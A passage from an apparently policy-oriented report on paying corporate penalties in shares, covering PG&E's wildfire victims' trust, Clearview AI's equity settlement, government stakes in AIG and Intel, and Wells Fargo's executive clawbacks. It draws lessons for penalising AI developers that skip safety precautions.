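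The arrangement saved victims roughly $1.2 billion in tax on an eventual gain of about $2.9 billion, at the expense of federal and state revenue. PG&E also got a larger tax deduction when the shares sold for more, which softened the penalty for its owners. A law on equity fines would have to specify whether a company can deduct them.

### What victims received

The trust first paid 30% of each approved claim, in March 2021. It raised the total to 45% in 2022, 60% in 2023, and 66% and then 70% in 2024. In October 2026, a final payment brought the total to 71.25%, according to Fire Victim Trust (2026). A family with an approved claim of $300,000 therefore received $213,750, the last of it nearly eight years after the Camp Fire.

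The shortfall arose mainly because the settlement was too small, not because part of it was paid in shares. The trust approved $19.57 billion in claims, so even $13.5 billion paid in cash on the first day would have covered only 69%. Slow claims processing, as well as the shares, delayed payments. At the end of 2021, the trust held $4 billion in US Treasury bills but had decided only 36% of the claim forms it had received.

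The remaining gap is about $5.6 billion. A California law signed in September 2026 requires regulators to recommend by 2028 how utilities could cover it, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). The law applies to fires that utilities caused before July 12, 2019 (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*).

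### Fixing a penalty in dollars or in shares

If the trust had sold all its shares on the day it received them, at $9.03 each and without moving the price, it would have had about $11.05 billion including its cash, or 56% of the claims it later approved. The family with the $300,000 claim would have received about $169,000, compared with $207,000 if the shares had been worth the promised $6.75 billion. The family bore the risk of that $38,000 shortfall because the settlement fixed the number of shares.

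If the settlement had fixed the dollar amount instead, PG&E would have had to issue more shares. At $9.03, the whole company was worth about $17.5 billion, so $6.75 billion was 38.5% of it. Other shareholders held 1,464 million shares, and the dilution formula gives

n = 1,464 million × 0.385 / 0.615 ≈ 917 million

The trust would have received nearly twice as many shares, the share price would have dropped to about $7.36, and the other shareholders would have covered the shortfall.

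Fixing the dollar amount of a share payment works badly if the company's value collapses. At $4 a share, the trust would have needed 87% of PG&E, and below about $3.48 the whole company would not have been enough. PG&E was also selling billions of dollars of new shares to finance its exit from bankruptcy, and buyers would have offered less if they couldn't tell how many more shares victims might receive.

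A compromise is to fix the dollar amount but cap the fund's stake in the company. With a one-third cap, PG&E's victims would have started with shares worth $5.8 billion, closing about 60% of the gap. For Anthropic, a court would have to use the share price, because a multiple of earnings means little for a company that roughly breaks even.

### What changed at PG&E

PG&E's shares fell from about $70 in September 2017 to about $9 in July 2020, a loss of about 87%. Issuing the trust's shares explains only about $3 of that $61 fall, since without them the other shares would have been worth about $12 each. Investors had already marked the shares down for the fires, and PG&E had sold many new shares at a low price. Shareholders who sued the company got a $100 million settlement, according to Claim Depot's *PG&E Corp. $100M Securities Class Action Settlement*, or about 0.3% of the roughly $30 billion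 they had lost.

Losses on this scale did not work quickly as a deterrent. PG&E's shares had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2017, after the North Bay fires, and the Camp Fire followed in November 2018. This may be partly because a utility with tens of thousands of miles of power lines cannot repair them all in a year.

Prosecutors charged no executives (KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Counts of Manslaughter in Camp Fire*). Bill Johnson, the chief executive who entered the guilty pleas, had joined after the fire and was about to leave. The trust also took over PG&E's legal claims against the company's former directors and officers, and settled them for $117 million. Companies usually insure their directors against such claims, so the defendants probably paid little of the settlement themselves.

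PG&E has continued to cause fires. The Zogg Fire killed four people in September 2020, less than three months after the trust received its shares. PG&E's *Form 10-K* for 2025 still lists the Dixie Fire, the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2022 Mosquito Fire among the company's risks, and PG&E had paid $1,287 million over the Kincade Fire by the end of 2025. Each of these fires killed far fewer people than the Camp Fire, but deaths depend heavily on the wind and on which towns are in the way, so lower death tolls in a few fires are weak evidence that PG&E has become more careful.

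PG&E's precautions are easier to see. In 2021, a year after the dilution and during the Dixie Fire, it announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of power lines. That year it also began using settings that cut the power faster when something touches a line. Customers pay for most of this work through their bills, and utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so the regulator's spending decisions matter at least as much as owners' fear of another penalty. In September 2026, PG&E said it would postpone about $2 billion of investment after state wildfire reforms collapsed, according to *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026). That figure covers investment in general, so it does not show a cut in safety work.

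Supervision of PG&E increased at about the same time as the dilution. The company was already on federal probation, with an outside monitor, over a gas explosion that killed eight people in 2010. The state put an observer inside the company in May 2020 and repeatedly extended the contract, according to California's emergency services office (Cal OES, 2025). The utility regulator added a process that could end with PG&E losing its license, and another state office reviews its wildfire plans.

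Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of so many simultaneous changes at one company, but supervision probably contributed more to PG&E's safety improvements than the share payment did. Southern California Edison, whose owners had no such dilution, also insulated its lines and shut off power in dangerous winds. Handing over shares for past fires does not make the next fire more expensive for owners unless they expect to lose more shares after it.

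The trust could have pressed for safety as a shareholder. On most matters, it had to vote any shares above 9.9% of the total in the same proportions as other shareholders, but it could vote its whole stake freely on safety and the environment. This would be a useful rule for a victims' fund that owned part of an AI developer. But the trustee's job was to raise money for victims of past fires, and the trust had sold all its shares by the end of 2023.

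The wildfire fund that California created in 2019 to pay claims from later fires may even have weakened owners' incentives to prevent them. If a utility's carelessness causes a fire, the law limits how much it must repay the fund, which reduces its owners' maximum loss. The limit applies only if the utility has a valid safety certificate from the state and did not consciously disregard safety. PG&E put $4.8 billion into the fund on July 1, 2020, more than the victims' shares were worth that day. By December 2023, utilities had contributed about $8.7 billion and customers $2.9 billion, judging by the California Wildfire Fund's *2024 Statutory Report* (2024).

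Pooling also exposes each utility to the others' fires. California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned that claims from the Eaton Fire of January 2025 could use up the entire fund if Southern California Edison is liable. The state has since created a second account for later fires.

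## Clearview AI: a 23 percent stake instead of cash

In June 2024, lawyers for people suing Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, agreed to accept a 23% stake in the business. Clearview had no public share price, so unlike the PG&E fire victims, whose shares traded every day, the plaintiffs could not look up what their stake was worth. So far, Clearview is the only AI company that has agreed to pay in ownership because it could not pay in cash. A federal appeals court overturned the deal in July 2026 but did not object to the stake itself.

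### Too many faces, too little money

Clearview collects photographs from public web pages, including Facebook and Venmo, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The company had about three billion images when the New York Times wrote about it in January 2020. By June 2024 it had fifty billion, according to Schaack's 2025 article on the settlement, *Injury Equity*.

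The newspaper story led to many lawsuits, and a judicial panel combined eleven of them in Chicago as a class action. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, in this case nearly anybody in the United States whose face appears online. The strongest claims came from Illinois, where a company that collects face measurements without written consent can owe $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Californians could claim $750 each under a law against using people's pictures commercially without permission, and New Yorkers and Virginians relied on similar laws. No facial recognition case had yet led to a judgment under these three states' laws. People in other states could argue only that Clearview had enriched itself unjustly.

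The Illinois claims alone could have exceeded Clearview's entire value, which a 2024 estimate put at $225 million. At $1,000 per person, claims from 225,000 people would reach that amount, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents.

The appeals court's opinion, *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), quotes Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated between the two sides, as saying that Clearview could not afford a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. Winning at trial might not have helped the plaintiffs, because some of Clearview's lenders had first claim on its technology in a bankruptcy. In *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval*, Loevy, Kanovitz and Hanson (2024) told the trial judge that the company and the plaintiffs were "trapped together on a sinking ship". The lawsuit was scaring off the investors Clearview needed.

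Twenty-two states and Washington, D.C., opposed the deal and questioned whether Clearview was really so short of money. Hoan Ton-That, one of its founders, had predicted annual revenue of $1 billion or $2 billion within five or ten years. But a company can be short of cash and still have good prospects, and a stake in such a company can be worth more to victims than anything it could pay today.

### What the class agreed to take

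Clearview promised to pay the class when Clearview listed on a stock exchange or another company bought it. The payment would be the value of 23% of the company, based on the number of shares on September 6, 2023. The class would not have owned shares or had votes. Sidney Schenkier, another retired judge, would look after the stake as settlement master, with the right to inspect Clearview's books and question its managers twice a year.

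A listing or sale might never happen, so Schenkier had two other options. He could sell the right to the payment to an outside buyer, or he could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the trial court's final approval. The second option would expire on September 30, 2027.

The estimate of what the stake was worth is simple arithmetic:

0.23 × $225 million = $51.75 million

The lawyers' fee was 39.1% of that, or about $20.2 million, which leaves about $31.5 million before expenses. The claims administrator expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the 2025 ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal. The average payment would have been about $250 to $485.

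Each claimant from Illinois would have received ten portions of the money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Suppose 100,000 people claimed, with 25,000 from Illinois, 25,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from elsewhere. That makes 425,000 portions of about $74 each, so someone from Illinois would get about $741 and someone from Texas about $74.

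The settlement was expensive for a company of Clearview's size. Facebook paid $650 million over similar Illinois claims, but that was less than 1% of its value. In Brandon Garrett's study of public corporations, the average fine was 0.04% of the company's value.

### Pricing a company that nobody trades

The $225 million valuation was one outside estimate from early 2024. Loevy and colleagues write that Clearview was worth over $130 million in 2021 and raised money in January 2022 at a valuation of up to $201.75 million. They and Andersen saw the company's confidential accounts, but the trial judge approved the deal without examining Clearview's revenue statements.

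The $51.75 million may also be too high, because new shares increase the total, just as issuing 10% more shares gives a fund only 9.1% of a company. Suppose Clearview has 100 million shares. The class has a right to the price of 23 million more, so buyers in a listing would in effect divide the company's value by 123 million. The class would get 23/123, or 18.7%, of that value, about $42 million. The $51.75 million is right only if the valuation or the agreed share count already allowed for the settlement.

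Clearview also expected to sell more shares to investors, and the settlement gave the class only the same protection from dilution as the founders. Selling new shares at a fair price does not reduce the value of the class's stake. If investors put $75 million into a company worth $225 million, they own a quarter of a company worth $300 million. The class's 23% shrinks to 17.25%, which is still worth $51.75 million.

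But investors in startups often insist on preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If Clearview sold itself for $100 million, the new investors would take back their $75 million, and the class would get 23% of the remaining $25 million, or $5.75 million. If the investors also held ordinary shares, the class would get $17.25 million. The founders' shares would lose value in the same proportion, but founders who still ran the company could make up for it with new shares or higher pay.

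The right to 17% of revenue gave the class a minimum, though probably a low one. For that share to reach $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed revenue of $304 million between the final approval in March 2025 and the September 2027 deadline, or about $120 million a year. If its revenue were $20 million a year, the class could demand only about $8.6 million. Hamilton thought that Schenkier probably ought to take this money if Clearview had not listed or been sold by the deadline, and that the trial judge should therefore have estimated the amount.

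### Victims with a stake in the business they sued

Two members of the class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with help from the consumer group Public Citizen, arguing that the class might end up with nothing. Biometric Update reports that state attorneys general supporting them pointed out that similar settlements had guaranteed a definite sum. The appeals court answered that any payment in equity is uncertain, and that the realistic alternative was a bankruptcy in which the class might have collected a small fraction of its claims. The value could also go up. The court's reasoning is good if Clearview's finances were as bad as Andersen believed, but once two sides have settled, neither has much reason to challenge the figures that justify the settlement.

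The objectors also wanted Clearview to stop what it was doing, but the deal did not require any change. The court noted that a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred Clearview from selling access to most private companies. It thought that winning further restrictions would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up the company's money. Meanwhile, police searches on Clearview doubled to two million in the year to June 2024, according to Schaack.

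A 23% stake is also a weak deterrent for Clearview. Under Coffee's rule, a fine must exceed the gain from an offense divided by the chance of getting caught. Clearview had little to sell without the photographs, so its gain from collecting them was close to the whole value of the company. Collecting them would have been profitable even if the founders had been certain from the start that they would lose 23%. (Clearview admitted no liability, as Fortune (2024) reported, and most of the claims have not been tested at trial.) The same stake would deter an AI developer from skipping a precaution more strongly, because the developer gains only what the precaution would have cost.

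Weissman and Claypool also called it "fundamentally unfair" to make the victims' payment depend on the growth of the business they had sued to stop. Another objector, Lee, wanted the bad behavior to end, "not to be given a tiny fraction of the profits from it". Hamilton replied that the force of this complaint depended on whether Clearview's business was illegal. The objectors had not named a statute it clearly violated, and whether to ban facial recognition databases was a question for lawmakers. A court could not give that answer if an AI developer had caused a disaster by breaking a safety law.

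Schaack sees some merit in linking the payment to Clearview's growth. Each new customer can search the class members' faces, so a stake that rises with sales also rises with the harm. But very few of the people harmed would receive any money. Even 125,000 claimants are only about one in 2,000 American adults. If a new contract added $10 million to Clearview's value, the claimants would gain about $1.4 million after legal fees, and everyone else would get more searches and no money. (US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is among the customers, as Cushing and Masnick note on their blog, Techdirt.)

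The stake would also give the class a financial interest in opposing later victims' claims, because any damages or fines Clearview paid would reduce the value of its shares. France fined Clearview $5.7 million in 2023, and a class with a 23% stake would bear about $1.3 million of a fine that size. Similarly, after an AI catastrophe, a victims' fund with shares in the developer would have a financial reason to oppose penalties for a later catastrophe.

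### When should a court accept a stake?

Schaack proposes four tests for judges to apply to settlements like this one.

| What Schaack would require | Did the Clearview deal pass? |
|---|---|
| Proof that the company faces bankruptcy, that the stake beats what victims would get there, and that no other kind of settlement would work | Probably |
| An independent check of the company's value, preferably by people who know venture capital | Probably, going by public information |
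| Terms that protect the stake, such as extra shares if the company later sells shares cheaply | No |
| Limits on the company's future conduct, and a way for victims who don't want a stake to sell theirs to other victims | No |

For the second test, Schaack also looks at how the lawyers are paid, because lawyers who take cash while their clients take a stake may doubt the stake's value. The class's lawyers passed this test because they agreed to wait for their percentage. In a footnote, Hamilton called the idea of letting victims trade among themselves "intriguing".

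Schaack treats a stake as a last resort, whereas Coffee wanted courts to take shares for serious crimes even from companies that could pay in cash. Schaack's reason is that Clearview would pay nothing until later, which amounts to a loan from its victims. A healthy startup might want such a loan and could pretend to be poorer than it was to get one. This worry hardly applies to Anthropic, because new shares in a listed company dilute its owners on the day it issues them. It would apply to an unlisted developer, such as OpenAI, if a court accepted a promise of future payment instead of shares.

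### Nobody spoke for the rest of the country

The appeals court overturned the settlement because of how the lawyers had divided the money. None of the eight people who originally represented the class accepted the deal. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, all from states whose residents would get five or ten portions, and nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one portion.

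Hamilton did not say that the ten, five and one split was wrong, and thought the Illinois claims probably deserved the most. But in a fund of fixed size, more money for one group means less for another, and the court could not tell whether the split was fair when the losing group had no representative or lawyer of its own. The opinion cites an asbestos case in which people who were already ill had interests that conflicted with those of people who had only been exposed. Early claimants on the Manville asbestos trust received far more than later ones. An AI-assisted pandemic or chemical leak could create the same conflict between people who are already ill and people who may become ill.

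Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that the ruling sent the two sides back to negotiate. They seem not to have reached a new agreement yet. The delay could leave the guaranteed part of the deal worth very little. If a judge approved a similar settlement in March 2027 with the same September deadline, the 17% would cover only six months of revenue, or $1.7 million at $20 million a year. Clearview also faces a jury trial in a separate California lawsuit on March 1, 2027.

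### How much of a startup can victims own?

Andersen said the 23% stake took long and contentious negotiation. Too small a stake would have shortchanged the class, and too large a stake might have kept away the new investors Clearview needed to survive.

A large stake for the class could deter new investors for two reasons, even though someone who puts $75 million into a company worth $225 million before the investment gets a quarter of it, whoever owns the rest. First, the class was to receive money, not shares, so if Clearview raised $60 million by listing, it might have to hand over most of that to the class instead of spending it on the business. Second, the founders and staff need a reason to stay. If the class had 80% and a new investor then bought new shares amounting to a quarter of the company, the founders, staff and earlier investors would have 15% to divide among themselves, and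 some of the staff might do better by starting a rival company. Clearview could give them new shares, but that would dilute the investor who had just paid.

The ceiling on the stake is a matter of judgment, because a larger stake can be worth more even in a damaged company. A 50% stake would have paid the class more than 23% did if Clearview had kept more than 46% of its value, and an 80% stake would have done so if it had kept more than 29%. Nobody knows how investors would have reacted, and Clearview had an incentive to exaggerate their concerns during the negotiation. The Manville trust could own 80% of its company partly because Manville made its money from roofing and insulation and did not depend on selling new shares.

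Frontier developers are more like Clearview in this respect. Anthropic got nearly half of its cash by selling shares in November 2026. If its victims held ordinary shares, Anthropic would at least not have to pass any of its new investors' money straight to them. But a victims' trustee selling a large holding would compete with Anthropic for the same buyers.

Schaack points out that the deterrent effect on startups may depend on how venture capitalists react. If they pay less for companies that look likely to hurt people, founders have a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. After the harm, however, the company's lawyers can use the same reluctance to argue that it should give up a smaller stake.

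If courts never took more than 23% of a company, the imaginary developer worth $1,000 billion could lose at most $230 billion in shares. Its $3 billion precaution, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, would then save it only $2.3 billion in expected penalties, so the developer would not pay for it. If courts also took all of its $50 billion in cash, the maximum loss would be about $270 billion, still short of the $300 billion at which the precaution breaks even. Courts that limit penalties because a company needs investors would recreate Coffee's deterrence trap, although the limit would be much higher than one set by the company's cash.

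## AIG and Intel: governments that took shares

Manville, PG&E and Clearview all promised part of their value to people they had harmed. The US government took shares for itself in the insurer American International Group (AIG) in 2008 and in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Neither stake was a fine, but both led to lawsuits over whether the government may demand shares, and both made the government part owner of a company that depended heavily on its decisions.

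### The price of a rescue

AIG had sold contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage debt. When house prices fell, its customers demanded cash. On Friday, September 12, 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion.

The following Tuesday, the Federal Reserve offered to lend AIG $85 billion in return for 12% interest, a new chief executive and 79.9% of the company. AIG's directors thought the alternative was bankruptcy, so they accepted with one vote against and without giving the shareholders a say.

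AIG did not have enough ordinary shares to hand over, because its charter allowed 5 billion and it had already issued about 3 billion. By the dilution formula, a 79.9% stake needed 3 billion × 0.799 / 0.201, or about 11.9 billion new shares. AIG instead issued preferred shares that the government could later convert into ordinary ones. In June 2009, shareholders refused to raise the limit to 9.2 billion, but they approved a "reverse split" that merged every 20 issued shares into one. This cut the issued shares to about 150 million and kept the 5 billion limit, which made room for the government's conversion. An equity fine could run into the same obstacle, which is why Coffee wanted a statute that lets courts authorize new shares.

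According to Prost (2017), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, the government converted its stake in 2011 and had sold all of it by December 2012, gaining at least $17.6 billion. That is about $31 a share, and at that price the old shareholders' 150 million shares were worth about $4.7 billion. A bankruptcy would probably have left them with nothing. AIG also repaid the loan, with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees.

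The AIG terms were a poorly targeted warning to other companies. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, the trial judge found that Morgan Stanley and Citibank also needed help, but borrowed at 3.25% to 3.5% and gave up no shares (Wheeler, 2015). He thought AIG was less to blame for the crisis than other major institutions, though the appeals court did not endorse that finding. If owners lose 80% of one company while the owners of similar companies lose nothing, companies learn to avoid being the first to run out of cash.

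### Starr's lawsuit

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011. AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg controlled Starr, and more than 274,000 other shareholders joined the case.

Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the government had committed an "illegal exaction". By his definition, quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, this happens when the government makes someone surrender property it has no authority to demand, in exchange for an action it does have authority to take. The Federal Reserve could make emergency loans and charge interest on them, but Wheeler found nothing in the law that let it take ownership in exchange for a loan. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written during the takeover that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

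The government argued that AIG's board had agreed to the terms. Wheeler answered that agreement is no defense to an illegal exaction, and that AIG had been in no position to refuse. But he awarded the shareholders nothing. They had to show what their shares would have been worth without the government's action, and AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Wheeler called this outcome troubling, because it lets the government impose almost any terms on a company it saves.

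In 2017 the appeals court threw out Wheeler's ruling without deciding whether the government had broken the law. Prost's opinion held that only AIG could bring the claim. New shares reduce the value of every existing share equally, so the court treated the injury as AIG's. A shareholder can sue on a company's behalf if the board wrongly refuses to, or cannot judge the matter impartially. Starr had tried this, but the trial court dismissed that part of the case in 2013, after AIG's board declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear Starr's appeal in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

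### What a regulator could demand without a statute

Suppose a regulator that can fine a developer only in cash offered to drop an investigation in return for 10% of the developer's shares. Under Wheeler's reasoning, this would be an illegal exaction even if the developer agreed. But his ruling no longer stands, and the appeals court left the question open.

Much would depend on whether the developer's board was willing to sue. If the board preferred to stay on good terms with the regulator, shareholders would have a hard time suing in its place. If the developer did sue, it could win far more than AIG's shareholders did, because a healthy company's shares would have been valuable without the government's help.

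The legal case for taking shares is stronger when a company gives them up to settle a debt. PG&E's fire victims, for example, had claims for money and accepted shares in place of some of it. The problem arises when a regulator that can fine a company only $1 million asks for shares worth billions, because it could never have collected them in court.

Demands of this kind would also do little to deter carelessness, even if nobody challenged them. What a company gives up depends on how badly it needs the government's help, not on how much harm it risked. Intel, for example, gave up shares even though it had not been accused of harming anyone.

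### Intel's tenth

The US government had awarded Intel grants, most of them under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories. In August 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month, Intel agreed to give the government about a tenth of its stock, and the government agreed to pay out the remaining $8.87 billion in grants.

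Intel (2025) described the deal as a purchase of 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or $25 each, and boasted that the country had paid nothing for them. If the grants count as payment, the government got a discount of roughly $2 billion. If the government owed Intel that money anyway, it got about $11 billion of stock in return only for paying sooner and with fewer conditions.

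Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the other terms:

- The government must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can vote as it likes on anything that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.
- It could not sell for the first year. After that, it can sell only through offerings to a wide group of buyers.
- About 159 million of the shares sit in escrow until the government pays the last $3.2 billion. If it never pays, for whatever reason, it still keeps half of any shares left there.
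- It also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. They cover another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's holding in its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51% within five years.

The warrants are the part of the Intel deal most like a penalty, because they put a price on one specific act and Intel knew that price in advance. If Intel sold control of its foundry when its shares were worth $25, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $5 below their value, which would cost the other shareholders about $1.2 billion. A similar warrant could become usable if an AI developer broke its own safety rules, but its purchase price would need to be close to zero to deter much.

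*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which the government's lawyer, David Shapiro of the Commerce Department, warns Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Calcalist reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also said Tan told him he did not want the grant money. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, so he will probably have to show that Intel's own board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The AIG appeal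 left this kind of claim open to shareholders. A federal judge in Delaware is scheduled to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former defense official, counts about 30 deals like Intel's. She welcomes the lawsuit because Congress has done little to challenge the administration's reading of the law.

### Proposals for AI developers

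In June 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, with Anthropic staying out. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that a few weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies should each give such a fund a 5% stake. At the valuations given earlier, 5% would be worth about $56 billion at Anthropic and $43 billion at OpenAI, whose foundation would bear around a quarter of the cost.

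Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stake ten times as large. His bill would levy a one-time tax, payable in stock, that gives the public half of each large AI company. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). A critical analysis by the American Action Forum notes that a seven-member commission would vote the shares and that the bill would override company rules on issuing new ones. The bill would give the government explicit legal authority to take shares, which in Wheeler's view the Federal Reserve lacked when it took its stake in AIG. Roll Call thought the bill had little chance under a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but supporters would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

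Senator Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay every American more than $1,000. It also says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would not owe anybody money, but a fund that owned half of the AI industry would take half of the industry's losses. An AI catastrophe would therefore reduce the fund's value just when the country most needed the money.

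None of these plans is a penalty. A careful developer would give up the same 5% or 50% as a careless one, so the stake gives neither a reason to take more care. The stake could also weaken later penalties. If the government owned half of a developer and fined the company $100 billion in cash, $50 billion of the fine would come out of the value of the public's own shares.

Sanders offers control as a different route to safety. He wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the commission could vote against a dangerous release. Its members would need the right expertise, but the five areas that Reason (2026) lists for them include labor, privacy and national security, and not the safety of AI models. At Anthropic, the founders could also outvote the commission on general matters unless the law overrode the company's share classes.

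### When the regulator is also an owner

The usual worry is that a state with shares in a developer will be lenient with it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this concern about the possible 5% stake in OpenAI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly to protect themselves from regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), however, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

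The imaginary developer's owners expected to gain $17 billion from its risky release, while outsiders bore $40 billion of expected harm that the company could not pay for. A state that owned part of the company would be tempted by its share of the gain, but some of the harm would also fall on its budget, through disaster relief and lost taxes.

| State's stake | Its expected gain from the release | Portion of the $40 billion that would cancel the gain |
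|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.85 billion | 2.1% |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | 4.3% |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | 21% |

A finance ministry that did this calculation honestly would probably oppose the release if the government held a 10% stake, since a national government would surely pay for more than 4% of a catastrophe. With a 50% stake, the answer is less clear. Officials may not do the calculation at all, because the gain would show up in the share price within days, while the harm has a 99% chance of never happening and, if it did happen, might not come before the next election.

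The conflict also exists to some extent already, because the US government takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which is a bit like owning a fifth of every company without votes. But a developer that roughly breaks even pays little tax, whereas a stake in it gains value whenever investors expect faster growth.

A state that owns shares sometimes cares more about its other interests than about the money. In early 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company pushed for limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. If the government had held Anthropic shares on voting terms like Intel's, it would have had to vote with the board on routine business but could have voted freely against such limits.

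Intel warned investors that the government's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the government's power over laws affecting Intel could deter possible merger partners. It also warned that foreign governments may now treat it differently. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of Intel's revenue in 2024.

### Three ways to limit the conflict

Non-voting shares would stop the state from running the company through its votes, but the state would still have a financial interest in the share price, which a regulator can raise by approving a release. They would also deny a public fund the vote on safety that PG&E's victims' trust had.

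An independent trustee puts some distance between the officials who write the rules and the people who manage the shares. AIG's shares went into a trust, but the trust held them for the Treasury's benefit, and Wheeler still described AIG's board as government-controlled. Although a trustee can keep politicians from using the shares to pressure the company, officials would know that a lenient decision made the public's holding more valuable.

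Of the three options, only selling quickly removes officials' motive to hold back bad news about the developer. But the government did not start selling its converted AIG shares until more than two and a half years after the rescue, and Intel's contract ruled out any sale in the first year. A quick sale also costs money. A trustee who sold a tenth of Anthropic at 10% below the listing price would give up about $11 billion. Officials would keep the motive until the last share was sold, so a deadline works best if a separate agency decides what to publish about safety.

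A simpler answer for an equity fine is to give the shares to victims and never to the state. After a near miss, though, hardly anyone may have a claim. A law could then send the shares to a fund for something unrelated to AI, such as medical research, with a trustee and a short deadline for selling them.

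## Wells Fargo: taking back executives' pay

A clawback takes pay from the people who ran a company, whereas dilution takes the same proportion from every owner, including those who had no say in what the company did. Wells Fargo carried out one of the largest clawbacks in corporate history after its staff opened accounts that customers had never authorized, as many as 2.1 million of them according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank also paid a fine and then spent seven years under a regulator's limit on its growth, so the case allows a rough comparison of three penalties on one company.

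### Accounts that nobody had asked for

Wells Fargo judged its branches by how many products they sold. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), commissioned by its independent directors, describes targets known as "50/50 plans" because the people who set them expected only half of the regions to meet them. Targets rose every January. In Los Angeles, branch managers ran through a gauntlet of district managers in costume to write their sales on a whiteboard. Employees who missed their targets feared for their jobs, and some met them by opening accounts without asking the customer.

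Senior people had plenty of warning. An internal investigation found a rise in sales manipulation as early as 2004, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo*. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, resisted scrutiny and, with her risk officer, withheld the number of firings from the board. John Stumpf, the chief executive, blamed a few bad employees.

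Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 people over these sales. Its directors learned that total only on September 8, 2016, when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney for $185 million, about three days' profit. An executive who owned a thousandth of the bank's shares would have borne $185,000 of the settlement.

### What the board took back

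Over the next seven months, the directors took far more than that from individual executives.

| Who lost pay | What the bank took | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Share awards he had not yet earned in full | $41 million |
| John Stumpf | Pay he had received in March 2016 under a 2013 award | $28 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Share awards she had not yet earned in full | $19 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Stock options she had earned but not used | $47 million |
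| Eight other senior executives | Their 2016 bonuses and up to half of a 2014 share award | $32 million |

With smaller amounts from others, the total came to more than $180 million, according to Wells Fargo (2017). Only Stumpf's $28 million, about a sixth of the total, was money the bank had clearly already paid out. Most of the rest was shares, options and bonuses that it could cancel or withhold. Taking back money that someone has already banked, spent or paid tax on is much harder, and may need a lawsuit.

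The clawback was almost exactly the size of the fine, but it fell on about a dozen people instead of all the shareholders. It came too late to change how Tolstedt or Stumpf did their jobs, because Tolstedt had left the retail bank in July 2016 and Stumpf resigned that October. Any benefit had to come from the example it set for other executives.

### Seven years without growth

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It would also replace four directors that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

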